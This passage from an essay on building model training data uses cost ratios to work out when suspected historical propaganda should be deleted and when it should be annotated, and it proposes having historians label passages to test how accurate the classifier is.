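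If the builder thinks losing a testimony is four times as bad as leaving in a piece of propaganda, removing a document makes sense only when it is more than 80% likely to be propaganda. If an unnecessary note is a twentieth as bad as a missing one, the builder should annotate any document that is more than about 5% likely to be propaganda. Software too unreliable to decide which documents to delete may therefore be good enough to decide which ones get a note.

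Adding a note by mistake does little harm only if the note is merely unnecessary. A note that presents the forged Jesuit oath as genuine does damage, and a note that criticises the judge for quoting the *Gazette* would teach a model to confuse a ruling against hatred with hatred. An annotator can limit the risk by starting with facts from the catalogue, such as the date, the author and the kind of document, which are useful whether or not the classifier was right. These facts could also help the classifier distinguish a column from a court ruling, which it otherwise has to do from three sentences.

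Before using any of these programs to delete or rewrite text, a builder could test whether it can tell propaganda from the rulings, memoirs and histories that quote it. Two historians could each label 1,000 old passages that include plenty of both kinds. At three minutes per passage, this would take them 100 hours in total. The builder could then measure the software's overall accuracy to within about three percentage points, which would not be possible with only fifteen passages.
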